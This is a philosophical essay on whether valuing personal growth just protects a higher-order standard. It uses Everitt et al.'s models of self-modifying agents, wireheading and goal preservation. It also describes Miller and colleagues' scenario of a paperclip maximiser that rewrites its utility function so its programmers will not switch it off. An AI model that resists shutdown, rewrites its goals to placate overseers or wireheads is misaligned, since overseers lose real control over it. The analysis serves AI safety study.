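In 1932 Otto Neurath, an Austrian social scientist, illustrated this kind of revision by comparing scientists to sailors who must repair their ship in mid-voyage and can never take it apart in a dock. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s. Another member, Moritz Schlick, looked for a fixed foundation for knowledge in statements about immediate experience. Neurath thought science had no such foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he held that when an observation report conflicts with a theory, scientists may give up the report instead of the theory.

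The sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. Later they can stand on the new planks and replace the ones they stood on before. They may eventually replace the whole ship, though never all at once. Watson thought something close to this about a person's ends.

*Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) objects that a crew can replace a hull plank by plank only in dock, because a ship that lost a plank at sea would soon sink. The objection is about ships, but people may have values that resemble planks below the waterline. A woman who stopped caring whether her opinions of herself were true might never again revise anything for a good reason, so she would have to keep that concern for as long as she wanted to improve. Showing that every agent has such a value would take a separate argument. Watson's point requires only that an agent have some values to judge from at each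 moment.

The defender can make better use of the picture by pointing out that the sailors never change their minds about what a ship is for. They judge every repair by whether it keeps the water out. Someone revising her idea of a good life may have no such test. If she replaces that idea, and then replaces the replacement, it is unclear why the result should count as better and not just different.

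### Change or improvement

*The Poison of Subjectivism* (Lewis, 1967) argues that progress is impossible without a changeless standard. C. S. Lewis first published the essay in 1943 (Gardom, 2017, *Francis Gardom revisits a classic*), with Nazi Germany in mind. If "good" meant only what each people had learned to approve, he argued, nobody could call one people's morality better than another's, or say that morality had improved over time. He compared moral progress to a train, which cannot get nearer to a terminus that moves as fast as it does, and to a sum, which a pupil can get more and more nearly right only if the right answer stays the same.

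In this argument, the good itself stays fixed. Lewis granted that people's ideas of the good can improve, and the argument does not require them to keep any one idea, just as a traveller may correct his map many times on the way to a station that does not move. The charge that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level is about the agent's idea of the good, since the criterion the agent is said to preserve is its own.

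Lewis also believed that people share some lasting values. He thought that nobody can invent a new value, and that anyone who attacks traditional morality must borrow a piece of it. One reformer keeps the duty to cherish one's children and builds an ethic on the claims of posterity, while another keeps the duty to feed the hungry and cares only about production and distribution. These two keep different maxims, so even if Lewis is right that every reformer keeps some traditional maxim, it does not follow that they all keep the same one.

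Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Larry Laudan held that scientists can rationally change their methods as well as their theories. John Worrall objected that, if no principles stay fixed, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to accept now. Laudan replied that being permanent does not make a principle better justified. Even if people had reasoned the same way since science began, a critic could still ask what justified their reasoning. This seems right, and it applies to values too, since the cult member's ideal of obedience would be no better if she held it her whole life.

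Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, argues that Laudan can also explain progress. In Laudan's view a rule of method is advice about how to reach some aim, so evidence can show that a newer rule reaches the aim more reliably than an older one. Scientists who adopt the newer rule because of that evidence have made progress, even if they later give it up too.

This part of the reply works less well for final values. Evidence can show that one way of testing drugs identifies effective ones more often than another, because both ways have the same aim. It cannot show in this way that honesty is better than loyalty to someone who values both for their own sake, not as means to something else. Even in science, Laudan needed some common ground to compare methods, and he relied on the ordinary principle that what has worked better in the past will probably work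 better in future. Sankey points out that this principle is open to revision too, but people who disagree about methods still have to share it while they compare them.

So the defender seems to be right that we can call a series of changes an improvement only if we judge its start and end by the same standard. But that standard may be held by whoever makes the comparison, rather than by the person who changes. A teacher can compare a boy's handwriting at seven with his handwriting at twenty and see that it has improved, whatever the boy thought good handwriting was in the years between.

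The defender may answer that a person who values growth wants to direct how she changes, not just hope that somebody will one day approve of the result. If her only guide is her current standard, and that standard keeps changing, she may end up as someone she would have hated to become.

### Eight small steps

Imagine an auditor who values honesty and loyalty to his colleagues, each for its own sake. When he compares actions, he gives honesty a weight of 0.9 and loyalty a weight of 0.1. He distrusts sudden changes of values but thinks a sensible person adjusts to experience, so he approves any change that moves at most 0.1 of the weight from one value to the other.

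One day he finds that a colleague has padded an expense claim. Reporting it would be completely honest and completely disloyal, so it scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Keeping quiet scores 0.1, so he reports it.

His colleagues are good to him over the years, and every year he moves 0.1 of the weight from honesty to loyalty. After four years the two weights are equal, and he could either speak up about a padded claim or keep quiet. After five years he keeps quiet. After eight, honesty has a weight of 0.1 and loyalty 0.9. He approved each step by the standard he had at the time. Yet if someone had offered him the final weights at the beginning, he would have refused them, because they differ from his original weights by 0.8, eight times as much as he allowed.

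*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a more violent case. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Each version of Gandhi is willing to become 5% more murderous than he already is, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But after taking them he cares slightly less about peace, so he takes five more, and this continues until he is rampaging through Delhi. Unlike Gandhi, who knows he is selling something he values, the auditor may think throughout that he is growing wiser.

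The defender could point out that something in the auditor did stay fixed, because for eight years he approved only steps of up to 0.1. So suppose that whenever he changes his weights, he may also reset the limit for the next step. The table gives his weight on honesty if he always moves as far towards loyalty as the limit allows, stopping when honesty reaches 0.1.

| Steps taken | Limit stays at 0.1 | Limit doubles each time | Limit halves each time |
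|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7125 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7008 |

If the limit doubles, he reverses his weights in four steps instead of eight. If it halves every year, the steps add up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never reaches 0.2. His weight on honesty then stays above 0.7 however long he continues, and he goes on reporting padded claims. Keeping a rule fixed therefore doesn't necessarily protect the value it governs, since an auditor who halves his limit every year keeps most of his honesty, while one who never changes it loses nearly all of it.

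"Halve the limit each time" would be a fixed rule if he followed it. But he might choose each new limit separately, because he grows more cautious with age, and he could choose differently in any year. After the first step he might set the limit at 1, and the second step could take him anywhere. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's when people who change their rules also change their opinion about how to change rules. Once the limit is open to revision, the auditor's first standard no longer restricts where he may end up, although he still approves every step.

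### From the start, from the end, or step by step

The whole series was a disaster by the auditor's first standard, but that does not settle whether he got worse. Suppose the cult member begins with a weight of 0.9 on obedience and 0.1 on independence, and she too approves small adjustments. Eight steps later she has reversed her weights and left the cult. She would have rejected this result by her first standard as firmly as the auditor would have rejected his, but most people would say she had improved.

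Judging a change by the values someone ends up with is too easy a test. The loyal old auditor thinks his younger self was a prig and that every change made him more sensible, but someone drawn gradually into a cult would be just as pleased with how she had changed. Worrall made the same complaint about judging scientific progress by the standards we happen to accept now. Sankey answers that scientists may judge the past by their present methods, provided those methods are better justified than the old ones. The auditor might have a similar defence if he changed because he had seen his reports ruin people over honest mistakes, but a much weaker one if he changed because the firm promoted auditors who kept quiet.

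Approval at each step does not guarantee improvement either. The auditor approves any shift of up to 0.1 in either direction, so he could take eight more steps and return to the weights he started with. If every approved step were an improvement, he would be better after those sixteen steps than he was at the start, even though his values would be the same.

He could avoid this absurdity by being more particular about the weights he prefers. Suppose he always thinks the best weight for honesty is 0.1 lower than its current weight, until he reaches 0.1. Then he counts every step towards loyalty as an improvement and never approves a step back. But at the beginning he thinks 0.8 would be ideal and 0.1 appalling, so he still ends up with weights that are appalling by his first standard.

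Lewis proposed that a change in morality is a real advance if people who accept the old rule can recognise the new one as an extension of the same principle. This is a much stricter test than requiring each change to be small. His example of an advance was the move from a rule against treating others as you would not wish to be treated to a rule that you should treat them as you would wish to be treated. He called Nietzsche's morality a mere innovation, because people could accept it only by scrapping the morality they already had. But the test compares each rule only with the one before, so a long enough chain of extensions might end in something that the people at the beginning would not recognise.

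An agent that foresees such a chain can try to prevent it. Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The auditor could likewise make a binding promise never to let honesty fall below 0.7. This would be prudent by his first standard, but the cult member would have the same reason, by her first standard, to bind herself to obedience before she took any step towards leaving.

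## What a decision model says an agent with a growth value will protect

The auditor lost his honesty because he judged each step on its own. An agent that looked ahead to the end of the series, and judged it by the values it held at the start, would have refused the first step or found a way to stop. Everitt and colleagues built a mathematical model of agents that can look ahead like this and rewrite their own goals. We can use the model to work out what an agent with a growth value will defend.

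### Actions that change the agent

In the model, an agent acts, its environment sends back an observation, and the agent acts again. The agent has beliefs about which observations will follow which actions, and a utility function, *u*, which gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The agent wants the highest total score, with later scores reduced by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a point one step away counts for 0.9 of a point now, and a point two steps away counts for 0.81.

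Every action does something in the world, such as moving a knight, and also picks the agent's utility function for the next step, which may be the one it already has. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pick any utility function at any time. Real agents have far less control over themselves, but they wanted to show that an agent could have this power and not use it.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a machine that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The machine finds a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and acquire a utility function that awards the full 1 point whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways it could do this. In the formulas below, *t* is the present step, *k* runs over the present and all later steps, *h*<sub>k</sub> is what has happened in the world up to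 step *k*, and E is an average over the futures the agent expects.

- Hedonistic: E<sub>plan</sub> [ Σ γ<sup>k−t</sup> *u*<sub>k+1</sub>(*h*<sub>k</sub>) ]
- Ignorant: E<sub>plan</sub> [ Σ γ<sup>k−t</sup> *u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>k</sub>) ]
- Realistic: E<sub>real</sub> [ Σ γ<sup>k−t</sup> *u*<sub>t</sub>(*h*<sub>k</sub>) ]

An agent with the subscript "plan" expects to keep following its present plan even if it changes its goals, while one with the subscript "real" expects its later self to act on whatever goals it has then.

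The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then, so it types the command. It will then collect 1 point at every step, for the highest possible total of 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent scores the future by its present function but does not see that new goals would change how it plays. It expects to win as many games either way, so it is indifferent to typing the command and may wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a later self that got 1 point for any move would have no reason to play well. That future would contain fewer wins and so score lower by its present function, so it does not type the command.

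Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally by its first utility function, *u*<sub>1</sub>, every later version of it will also act optimally by *u*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose the agent were about to hand over to a successor that would act worse, by *u*<sub>1</sub>, after some possible observation. It could instead hand over to one that acts as the original would, which would do better after that observation and at least as well after every other. An optimal agent would choose this second successor, so its successor must also be optimal by *u*<sub>1</sub>. The same reasoning applies to every later successor.

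The theorem implies that the agent will protect how it acts rather than the exact wording of its goals. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute its moves faster, if it will play as well afterwards. The theorem also applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to. The agent would have no reason to object to a successor that would play terribly from a position it will never reach.

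### Adding a judge

A growth value can go into the utility function as a judge, *J*, that approves or rejects the values the agent ends up with. In a made-up example, where scores are totals over the agent's whole future, the agent scores 10 if it keeps its present values. If it instead takes up a course of study that would change its values, it would neglect its old pursuits and get only 4 from them, but it would get another 8 if *J* approved of its new values. *J* would approve, so studying scores 12 and the agent studies.

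Suppose someone offers to replace *J* with another judge, *J′*, before the course begins. Under *J′* the agent would study different things and end up with values that *J′* approves and *J* rejects. A realistic agent scores this future by its current function, which contains *J*, so it counts the 4 points but not the 8, and it refuses the offer. This makes the relocation charge exact, because the agent will give up its present values for 12 points but won't give up the judge that awards 8 of them.

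The other two agents would not protect *J* in this way.

| Option | Realistic | Ignorant | Hedonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present values | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep *J* and study | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Replace *J* with *J′* and study | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Install a judge that rewards staying the same, and skip the study | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The ignorant agent expects to study the same things under either judge, so it has no preference between them. The hedonistic agent starts with a growth value but replaces it at the first opportunity, because it does best by installing a judge that gives it the 8 points for staying exactly as it is.

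Even the realistic agent defends *J* only where losing it would lower its score. If *J′* would lead to values that *J* also approves, the swap scores 12 and the agent has no reason to resist it. If the agent gets all 8 points on the day *J* approves the new values, it has no reason to protect *J* after that day. It has a lasting reason to protect *J* only if it keeps earning points for as long as *J* approves its values.

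The theorem does not strictly apply to this agent. Everitt and colleagues assume that a utility function scores what happens in the world and ignores any changes the agent makes to itself, whereas *J* awards points for such changes. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) restates the result with this restriction made explicit. The agent must foresee the effects of self-change, judge them by its current utility function, and have a reward function that does not itself endorse self-modification. A growth value fails the last condition. The comparison of 12 with 4 at the moment of choice still applies, but the guarantee that every later version will act optimally by the first utility function does not.

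The model does show why a growth value has to be part of what the agent wants. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose designers made its utility function change as it learns but did not make it value that learning. A realistic agent of this kind will want to modify itself to stop learning, because it expects each change to its utility function to make its later actions worse by its present one. An agent that grows only because it was built to would therefore stop its own growth if it could, but the agent with *J* would not, because *J* rewards growth.

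### When the agent can make mistakes

Someone who studies in order to become better usually cannot tell in advance what she will come to value. The model can represent this uncertainty with *p*, the probability the agent assigns to *J* approving its new values. Studying then scores 4 + 8*p*, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above 0.75. The agent therefore needs to be fairly confident that *J* will approve its new values, but it does not need to know what they will be.

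Poor choices are more dangerous than uncertain beliefs. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) dropped the assumption that the agent always chooses perfectly and let it fall short of the best possible expected total by up to a small amount ε. They proved that after *t* steps, its later self may be losing as much as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, up to the largest possible loss, because losses far in the future hardly count at the start. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. An agent that may fall short by 1 point at the start could then be losing 10 after about 230 steps and all 100 after about 460. Handing its future to a terrible successor 460 steps later lowers the total it expects at the start by less than a point.

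Those are worst cases, which Tětek and colleagues do not claim every such agent would reach. They also found that other imperfections do not get worse with time. An agent that chooses perfectly but is too impatient, or has slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function, never comes to want a change that looks bad by its own standards. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, with γ again at 0.99, it loses at most 2 points out of 100 however long it runs. So a slightly careless agent may lose an excellent *J*, while one that chooses perfectly may keep a slightly mistaken *J*.

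*J* itself might be unreliable. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) observe that the earlier model "takes the evaluation of outcomes as given", and ask whether an automatic test could do the evaluating. They treat agents as computer programs and count a new program as an improvement if it actually performs better. They prove that no test that always gives an answer can approve every improvement and nothing else. Suppose the present program fails at some task. Someone can write a new program that runs the test on itself, then fails the task if the test approves it and succeeds if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way.

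A test can easily avoid approving bad changes by rejecting every change. The proof also doesn't apply under a time limit, because a candidate that has to run the whole test on itself will run out of time. But then the test measures only what a program can do within the limit. In one construction, a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to earn any credit. Each update passes the test and makes the program solve one more task quickly and two fewer slowly. After five updates, its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it solves at any speed has fallen from ten to five.

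These results are about programs, and a person's judgement of her own values is not an automatic test, but they reveal an ambiguity in the example. An agent that values passing *J* will defend *J* through all five updates, but one that values really being better, and uses *J* only to find out whether it is, should be willing to replace *J* with a more reliable test. Suppose *J* would lead the agent to values with a 70% chance of being really better, and *J′* to values with a 90% chance. Studying under *J* then scores 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 9.6, which is less than staying as it is, and studying under *J′* scores 11.2. The agent now accepts the swap it refused before, although to estimate those chances it must have some idea of "better" that doesn't come from *J*.

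### Trading the judge away

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the world does not react to changes in the agent's goals. In their model, the observation that follows an action depends on what the agent did, not on what it wants. This assumption does not hold for people, since whether anyone will lend a man money or marry him depends a good deal on what they think he wants.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explore what happens if others can see an agent's goals and respond to them. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can think about any subject as people can, and the orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In their opening story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch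 it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it actually changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

This doesn't contradict the idea behind the theorem, since the machine changes its utility function only because it expects to do better by its current one. Miller and colleagues make that expectation the first of three conditions that cover most such cases. The agent must also care how others will treat it, and they must be able to observe its utility function at least in part.

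The student would also give up *J* in exchange for something it valued enough. If a patron offered it something worth 9 points by its present function, on condition that it visibly adopt *J′*, the deal would score 4 + 9 = 13 and the student would accept. A person with a growth value might join an order that she expects to corrupt her judgement, because the order will feed her family. The model therefore supports only the weaker version of the relocation charge, in which the agent has a reason to keep its criterion but other reasons can outweigh it.

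Such bargains can go very wrong, even when the agent approves of each one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and, to trust each other, both adopt a utility function that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful machine that wants thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their new function, the extra thumbtacks more than make up for the loss of all paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting no paperclips to exist.

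The suggested remedy is for the paperclip maximiser, when it changes its utility function, to also make itself unwilling to change again unless the further change would be good by its original function. If it does this every time, each new change will have to be good by every utility function it has ever had. People who value growth might not want this restriction. Under it, the woman whose parents taught her to admire self-denial could, for the rest of her life, change her values only in ways that were good by that ideal.

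### The timing problem

Everything so far assumes that an agent should judge the future by the goals it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler question this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, where they deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

In one of their cases, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. A critic counts failures by the goal she had on Monday. Keeping it would have led to none and dropping it led to one, so the critic concludes that she made a mistake on Monday. Southan counts no failures either way, because Ronya no longer has the goal by Tuesday.

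The critic took this to mean that Ronya was scoring the future by goals she would have later, and compared her to the hedonistic agent. Southan replied that the argument was not about hedonistic agents, and that seems right. A hedonistic agent has a reason to swap a hard goal for an easy one, whereas Ronya's two options tie. She follows a fourth rule, under which a goal stops mattering once the agent no longer has it.

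But the options tie only if we count failures. If we count the cakes Ronya eats when someone offers them, keeping the goal scores one and dropping it scores zero. Similarly, after a swap to *J′*, the student never fails by a judge it still has, so Southan's rule counts no failure. Yet *J* approves of the values the student ends up with in one future and not in the other, so the futures do not tie if the student wants to end up with values that *J* approves. Southan's rule suits an agent that wants never to fall short of *J* while *J* is its judge. That is an odd aim for someone who hopes to improve, because she could achieve it by giving up that hope.

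Another critic thought the dispute was really about what it takes to have a goal. A man who tells his boss that he has a goal of finishing a report, but doesn't care whether it gets finished, doesn't have much of a goal. If having a goal includes caring whether the thing happens, even after one's mind has changed, then judging the future by one's present goals is part of having them. Southan, who thinks of a goal as an end the agent intends to bring about, thinks an agent could in principle have shallower goals. But the woman of thirty who is anxious about what she will be like at fifty plainly does care what happens later.

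Southan, Ward and Semler also distinguish instrumental rationality from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. This distinction is more awkward for the relocation charge. Southan regards it as trivial that an ends-rational agent might change its goals, because it might find reasons against them. A person who values growth is probably trying to be ends-rational. If she realized that her criterion of improvement was bad, she would take that as a reason to give it up. The realistic agent can't do this, because it counts only a loss of points against *J*, and *J* helps to decide what earns points.

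### What the model assumes about *J*

The realistic agent protects *J* because its formula uses *u*<sub>t</sub> where the hedonistic formula uses *u*<sub>k+1</sub>. With *u*<sub>k+1</sub> instead, the agent would abandon *J*. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge something similar about their own result, calling it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well as measured by their first utility function, since that is what they maximise.

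The theorem still establishes more than this. The realistic formula requires only that the agent judge by *u*<sub>t</sub> at each step *t*, so that every revision is judged by some standard. Everitt and colleagues derive the further claim that the same standard serves for all revisions. The derivation works because nothing in *u*<sub>1</sub> rewards a change of goals and nobody else responds to one, so a change that would make the agent's conduct worse is never worth making. With a growth value, the derivation fails. The student gives up its first utility function, at least in part, and judges by the new one from then on. Whether *J* survives in the new function depends on what *J* approves.

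Foresight can provide some protection instead. If *J* keeps awarding points, a realistic agent that foresees its whole future will not take a first step that *J* permits if later steps lead to values that *J* rules out. It will look for a safer course or restrict its own later choices. So the model gives a reason to think that an agent with *J* and excellent foresight will stay within what *J* permits, unless someone offers it enough to leave. The auditor could not see eight years ahead and so gets no such protection.

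None of this shows that an agent with a growth value must have a *J* to begin with. The illustration simply gave it one. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that chooses its own goals and uses a higher-order function to rate them. The function he studies most closely, expected prediction error, favours goals that will turn out better than the agent currently expects:

*U* = *V* − *V̂*

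Here *V* is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing a goal, and *V̂* is its current estimate. Once the agent has learned a maze, its estimate is accurate, *U* falls to zero, and it moves on to something else. It cannot cheat as the hedonistic agent does, by making everything rewarding, because then nothing would be a pleasant surprise. The agent keeps changing its goals but always selects them with the same function.

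Gershman also notes that anyone can redescribe a two-level agent as a one-level agent by treating its internal condition as part of its surroundings. The student's changes of value then become events in the world, like the capture of a bishop, and a single function scores them all. This is similar to redescribing a lifetime of changing goals as one goal that specifies what to pursue at each time, and we learn as little from it about whether the agent defends anything. Gershman's agent has no option of altering the function that rates its goals, so it keeps that function without trying to.

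## Whether a standard can approve its own replacement

The girl whose church taught her to trust her own conscience used one standard to approve its replacement. An argument from the theory of rational belief and a puzzle about constitutions both suggest that nobody can use their most basic standard this way. If so, the relocation charge is much stronger, because an agent could never deliberately replace a standard that cannot approve its own replacement.

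### Methods that recommend a rival

The argument about belief goes back to David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method, in his sense, is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. A gambler can use such a method to estimate how fast a horse will run, and also to estimate how accurate various inductive methods are, including his own. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A shopper who wanted to know which magazine to trust would first have to know whose ranking to trust.

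David Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Immodesty proves very little, as he illustrated with a borrowed example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But he thought that nobody could go on trusting a method that lacked immodesty. Anyone who trusts such a method and wants to be accurate should switch to the rival it rates as most accurate. If that method rates yet another more highly, they should switch again, until they reach an immodest one. Immodesty is therefore necessary for what Lewis called "stable trust".

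He tried this condition on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose someone has observed *s* things, of which *s*<sub>i</sub> belong to kind *i*, and there are *k* kinds altogether. A method in this family gives the next thing the following probability of belonging to kind *i*:

(*s*<sub>i</sub> + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

The number λ measures caution, and works like λ imaginary observations spread evenly over the kinds. Suppose a man draws one red ball from an urn of red and black balls. With λ = 2, he should think the next ball has a 2/3 chance of being red. With λ = 0, he should be certain that it will be red. David Lewis proved that, on one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample. If the sample is empty or everything in it is of the same kind, that method is λ = 0.

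David Lewis thought λ = 0 plainly unreasonable, but he kept the demand for immodesty and proposed looking for a different measure of accuracy or a wider choice of methods. He rejected the only method that met that demand, because of the beliefs it would lead to, and he relied on a sense of reasonable belief that was not one of the methods he was testing. People can likewise reject a criterion of improvement even if it gives no grounds for its own rejection, as the woman brought up on self-denial did for her children's sake.

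David Lewis held that a method that favours a rival is unstable. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that such a method is incoherent. The essay is about what to do when a respected adviser with the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion. On a conciliatory view, one should always move at least a little towards the adviser's opinion. But advisers also disagree about the conciliatory view, so someone who holds it and meets a respected opponent of it should move some way towards giving it up.

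Elga returns to the magazines to show what is wrong with this. Suppose *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, and also to follow the advice in a rival magazine, *Smart Shopper*, instead of its own. *Smart Shopper* advises readers to buy only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of the advice in *Consumer Reports*.

The same thing can happen with inductive methods. Elga adapts a case from the philosopher Hartry Field with two methods, M and N, and two belief states, X and Y. Nobody can be in both states at once.

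1. M prescribes belief state X for anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow.
2. N prescribes belief state Y for anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow.
3. M also prescribes that anyone who sees lightning should stop following M and start following N.

Suppose a follower of M sees lightning and then a rainbow. By line 1, she should adopt X. But by line 3 she should already be following N, so by line 2 she should adopt Y. M therefore requires two incompatible responses to the same experiences. The conflict would remain if M only required her to become unsure which method was right, since that would also change how she should respond to later evidence.

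Elga concludes that any fundamental policy, rule or method, meaning one whose use no other method governs or evaluates, must be "dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". A reader might complain that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors could reply that they cannot coherently recommend some toasters while also telling readers to follow a magazine that recommends different ones. For the same reason, a conciliatory view, on which people should move toward the opinions of those who disagree with them, may exempt itself. Someone who holds it can adjust their opinion about the weather when others disagree, but must keep their belief in the conciliatory view itself.

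A criterion of improvement looks like a fundamental method for changing one's values. If it can never recommend a rival, the agent may revise everything else but will never have a reason, by its own standards, to revise the criterion. That would strongly support the charge that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level.

### One larger rule

M contradicts itself because it switches to N after lightning but keeps its own instruction for what to do next. We can easily remove the contradiction by dropping that instruction and writing a larger rule: follow M until lightning, then follow N. In the table, M prescribes X after any rainbow, and N prescribes Y.

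| What the person sees | M | N | M until lightning, then N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without lightning | X | Y | X |
| Lightning, then rainbow | X, and also Y | Y | Y |

The larger rule never recommends a rival over itself. Elga counts two methods as rivals after a given experience only if they conflict about something that might come next. After lightning, the larger rule and N agree about everything, so N is not then its rival.

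People can plan to change their standards without contradicting themselves. A trainee surgeon may decide to rely on her supervisor's judgement until she qualifies and on her own after that. A defender of the view that valuing growth only moves goal preservation up a level will answer that she has followed a single rule that covers both periods, and has never given it up. Anyone can describe a planned switch as a fixed rule in this way.

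This description seems fair for the surgeon. She had the whole rule in mind from the start and cared about both halves. If the hospital proposed that she defer to a supervisor for life, she would object now to protect the rule, even though its second half does not yet apply. We would expect this if the charge is right.

But the same construction fits people who never had a rule. Suppose a kind man becomes cruel after a head injury. His life fits the rule "be kind until the injury, then be cruel", but he did not value this rule. If someone had shown it to him beforehand, he would have tried to prevent the injury. A good enough observer could write such a rule in advance for any predictable agent, just as anyone can redescribe a lifetime of changing goals as one long goal.

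We can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the agent would resist a change to the part of the rule that does not apply yet. The surgeon would resist it, but the man would have welcomed it.

The girl is a mixed case. Suppose her church also taught that she owed it a tenth of her income, and her conscience told her that the local hospital needed the money more. "Do what the church teaches" would then require her to pay the church and also, because the church teaches her to follow her conscience, not to pay it, which is the toaster problem. Her church presumably meant the teaching about money to give way to conscience, so the repaired standard is "do what the church teaches, except where your conscience objects". The defender can say with some justice that conscience already took priority before she noticed.

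Her later move from conscience to helping people is harder to treat this way. We could add a last clause to the rule, "and in the end do whatever most helps those your actions affect". But if someone had read her that clause when she was a child, she might well have thought it an excuse for doing wrong in a good cause. She came to accept it later, through a judgement of conscience she had not yet made as a child. Although the complete rule fits her life, she never held it and so could not have protected it.

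### Doubting a rule while following it

In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) argues that the contradiction in conciliatory views depends on an unstated premise. Suppose the arguments for some philosophical theory would, on their own, justify a confidence of 0.9. Many able philosophers reject the theory, so the conciliatory view requires a believer to lower his confidence to 0.52. But other able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so he must become less confident of that too. He now has less reason to defer to critics, so it seems he should raise his confidence in the theory above 0.52, even though the conciliatory view requires exactly 0.52.

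The conciliatory view does not by itself require him to go back up. He could doubt the view and stay at 0.52. The contradiction arises only if we add a principle that connects the levels, such as that someone who doubts a rule of belief should follow it less closely. Littlejohn's *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?* (2019) makes a similar point. A thinker can suspend judgement about whether conciliation is right and still conciliate, whereas a shopper cannot buy only toaster X and also buy only toaster Y. Littlejohn quotes the jurist John Austin's remark that no sensible utilitarian expects lovers to kiss "with an eye to the common weal".

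Christensen takes the added principle seriously, since it is strange to govern one's beliefs by a rule that one seriously doubts. The conciliatory view depends on a similar thought, that disagreement matters because it makes a person doubt his own reasoning. But the argument from self-undermining proves too much. Suppose someone thinks about a hard question for ten minutes, then learns that many cleverer people have studied it for years and unanimously reached the opposite answer. Surely he should become less confident. Yet the cleverer people could also reject any general rule that requires this, and the same argument would then count against that rule.

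He also objects to rules that exempt themselves. A philosopher who adopts such a rule reached it through ordinary, difficult reasoning, and is as likely to make a mistake there as anywhere else. To be certain of the rule, the philosopher would have to believe that they were unusually reliable on this subject or had been lucky.

Christensen concludes that rational people should respect evidence of their own errors and keep their confidence in line with what they think the evidence supports, but that these two ideals sometimes conflict. Someone with good evidence against a correct rule may have to fall short of one of them. Christensen extends this to an imaginary "Über-rule" that prescribes the best response to every situation. Anyone who wrote it down would find that other experts disputed it, and the best response to that situation might include some doubt about the Über-rule. Such doubt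 need not escalate, since the philosopher Matt Weiner has calculated a stable level of confidence for one rule that makes its followers doubt it.

If this is right, an agent can doubt its most basic standard. The woman who half believes that her ideal of self-denial is mistaken need not have a deeper ideal that she is sure of. Doubting a standard is not yet replacing it, but it weakens her reason to protect it, because someone who thinks her standard may well be wrong has less to fear from a change.

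### From belief to value

These arguments rely on features of belief that values may lack. David Lewis assumed a person who wants accuracy, measured the same way for every method. M and N therefore share a purpose, and M's own estimates can show that N serves it better. Two final values need not share a purpose, so each may come out best by its own measure, as paperclips do for the paperclip maximiser. This helps the defender, because it suggests that a final standard will usually rank above its rivals by its own measure, even without a rule requiring it to.

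An agent can approve a replacement for its criterion if it uses the criterion only to find out what is really better. For example, a student who uses a judge only to detect better values can swap it for a more reliable one, because both judges serve the same aim, much as two inductive methods both serve accuracy.

Adopting a standard also differs from adopting a method of belief. A person cannot coherently think that a method gives the wrong answers and believe those answers anyway. But an agent can have good reason to take on a value it now thinks mistaken, as the paperclip maximiser did to stop its programmers from switching it off. A standard can therefore recommend its own replacement without rating the replacement as more correct. Such a replacement is not much like growth, but it shows that we cannot apply Elga's conclusion to values without changing it.

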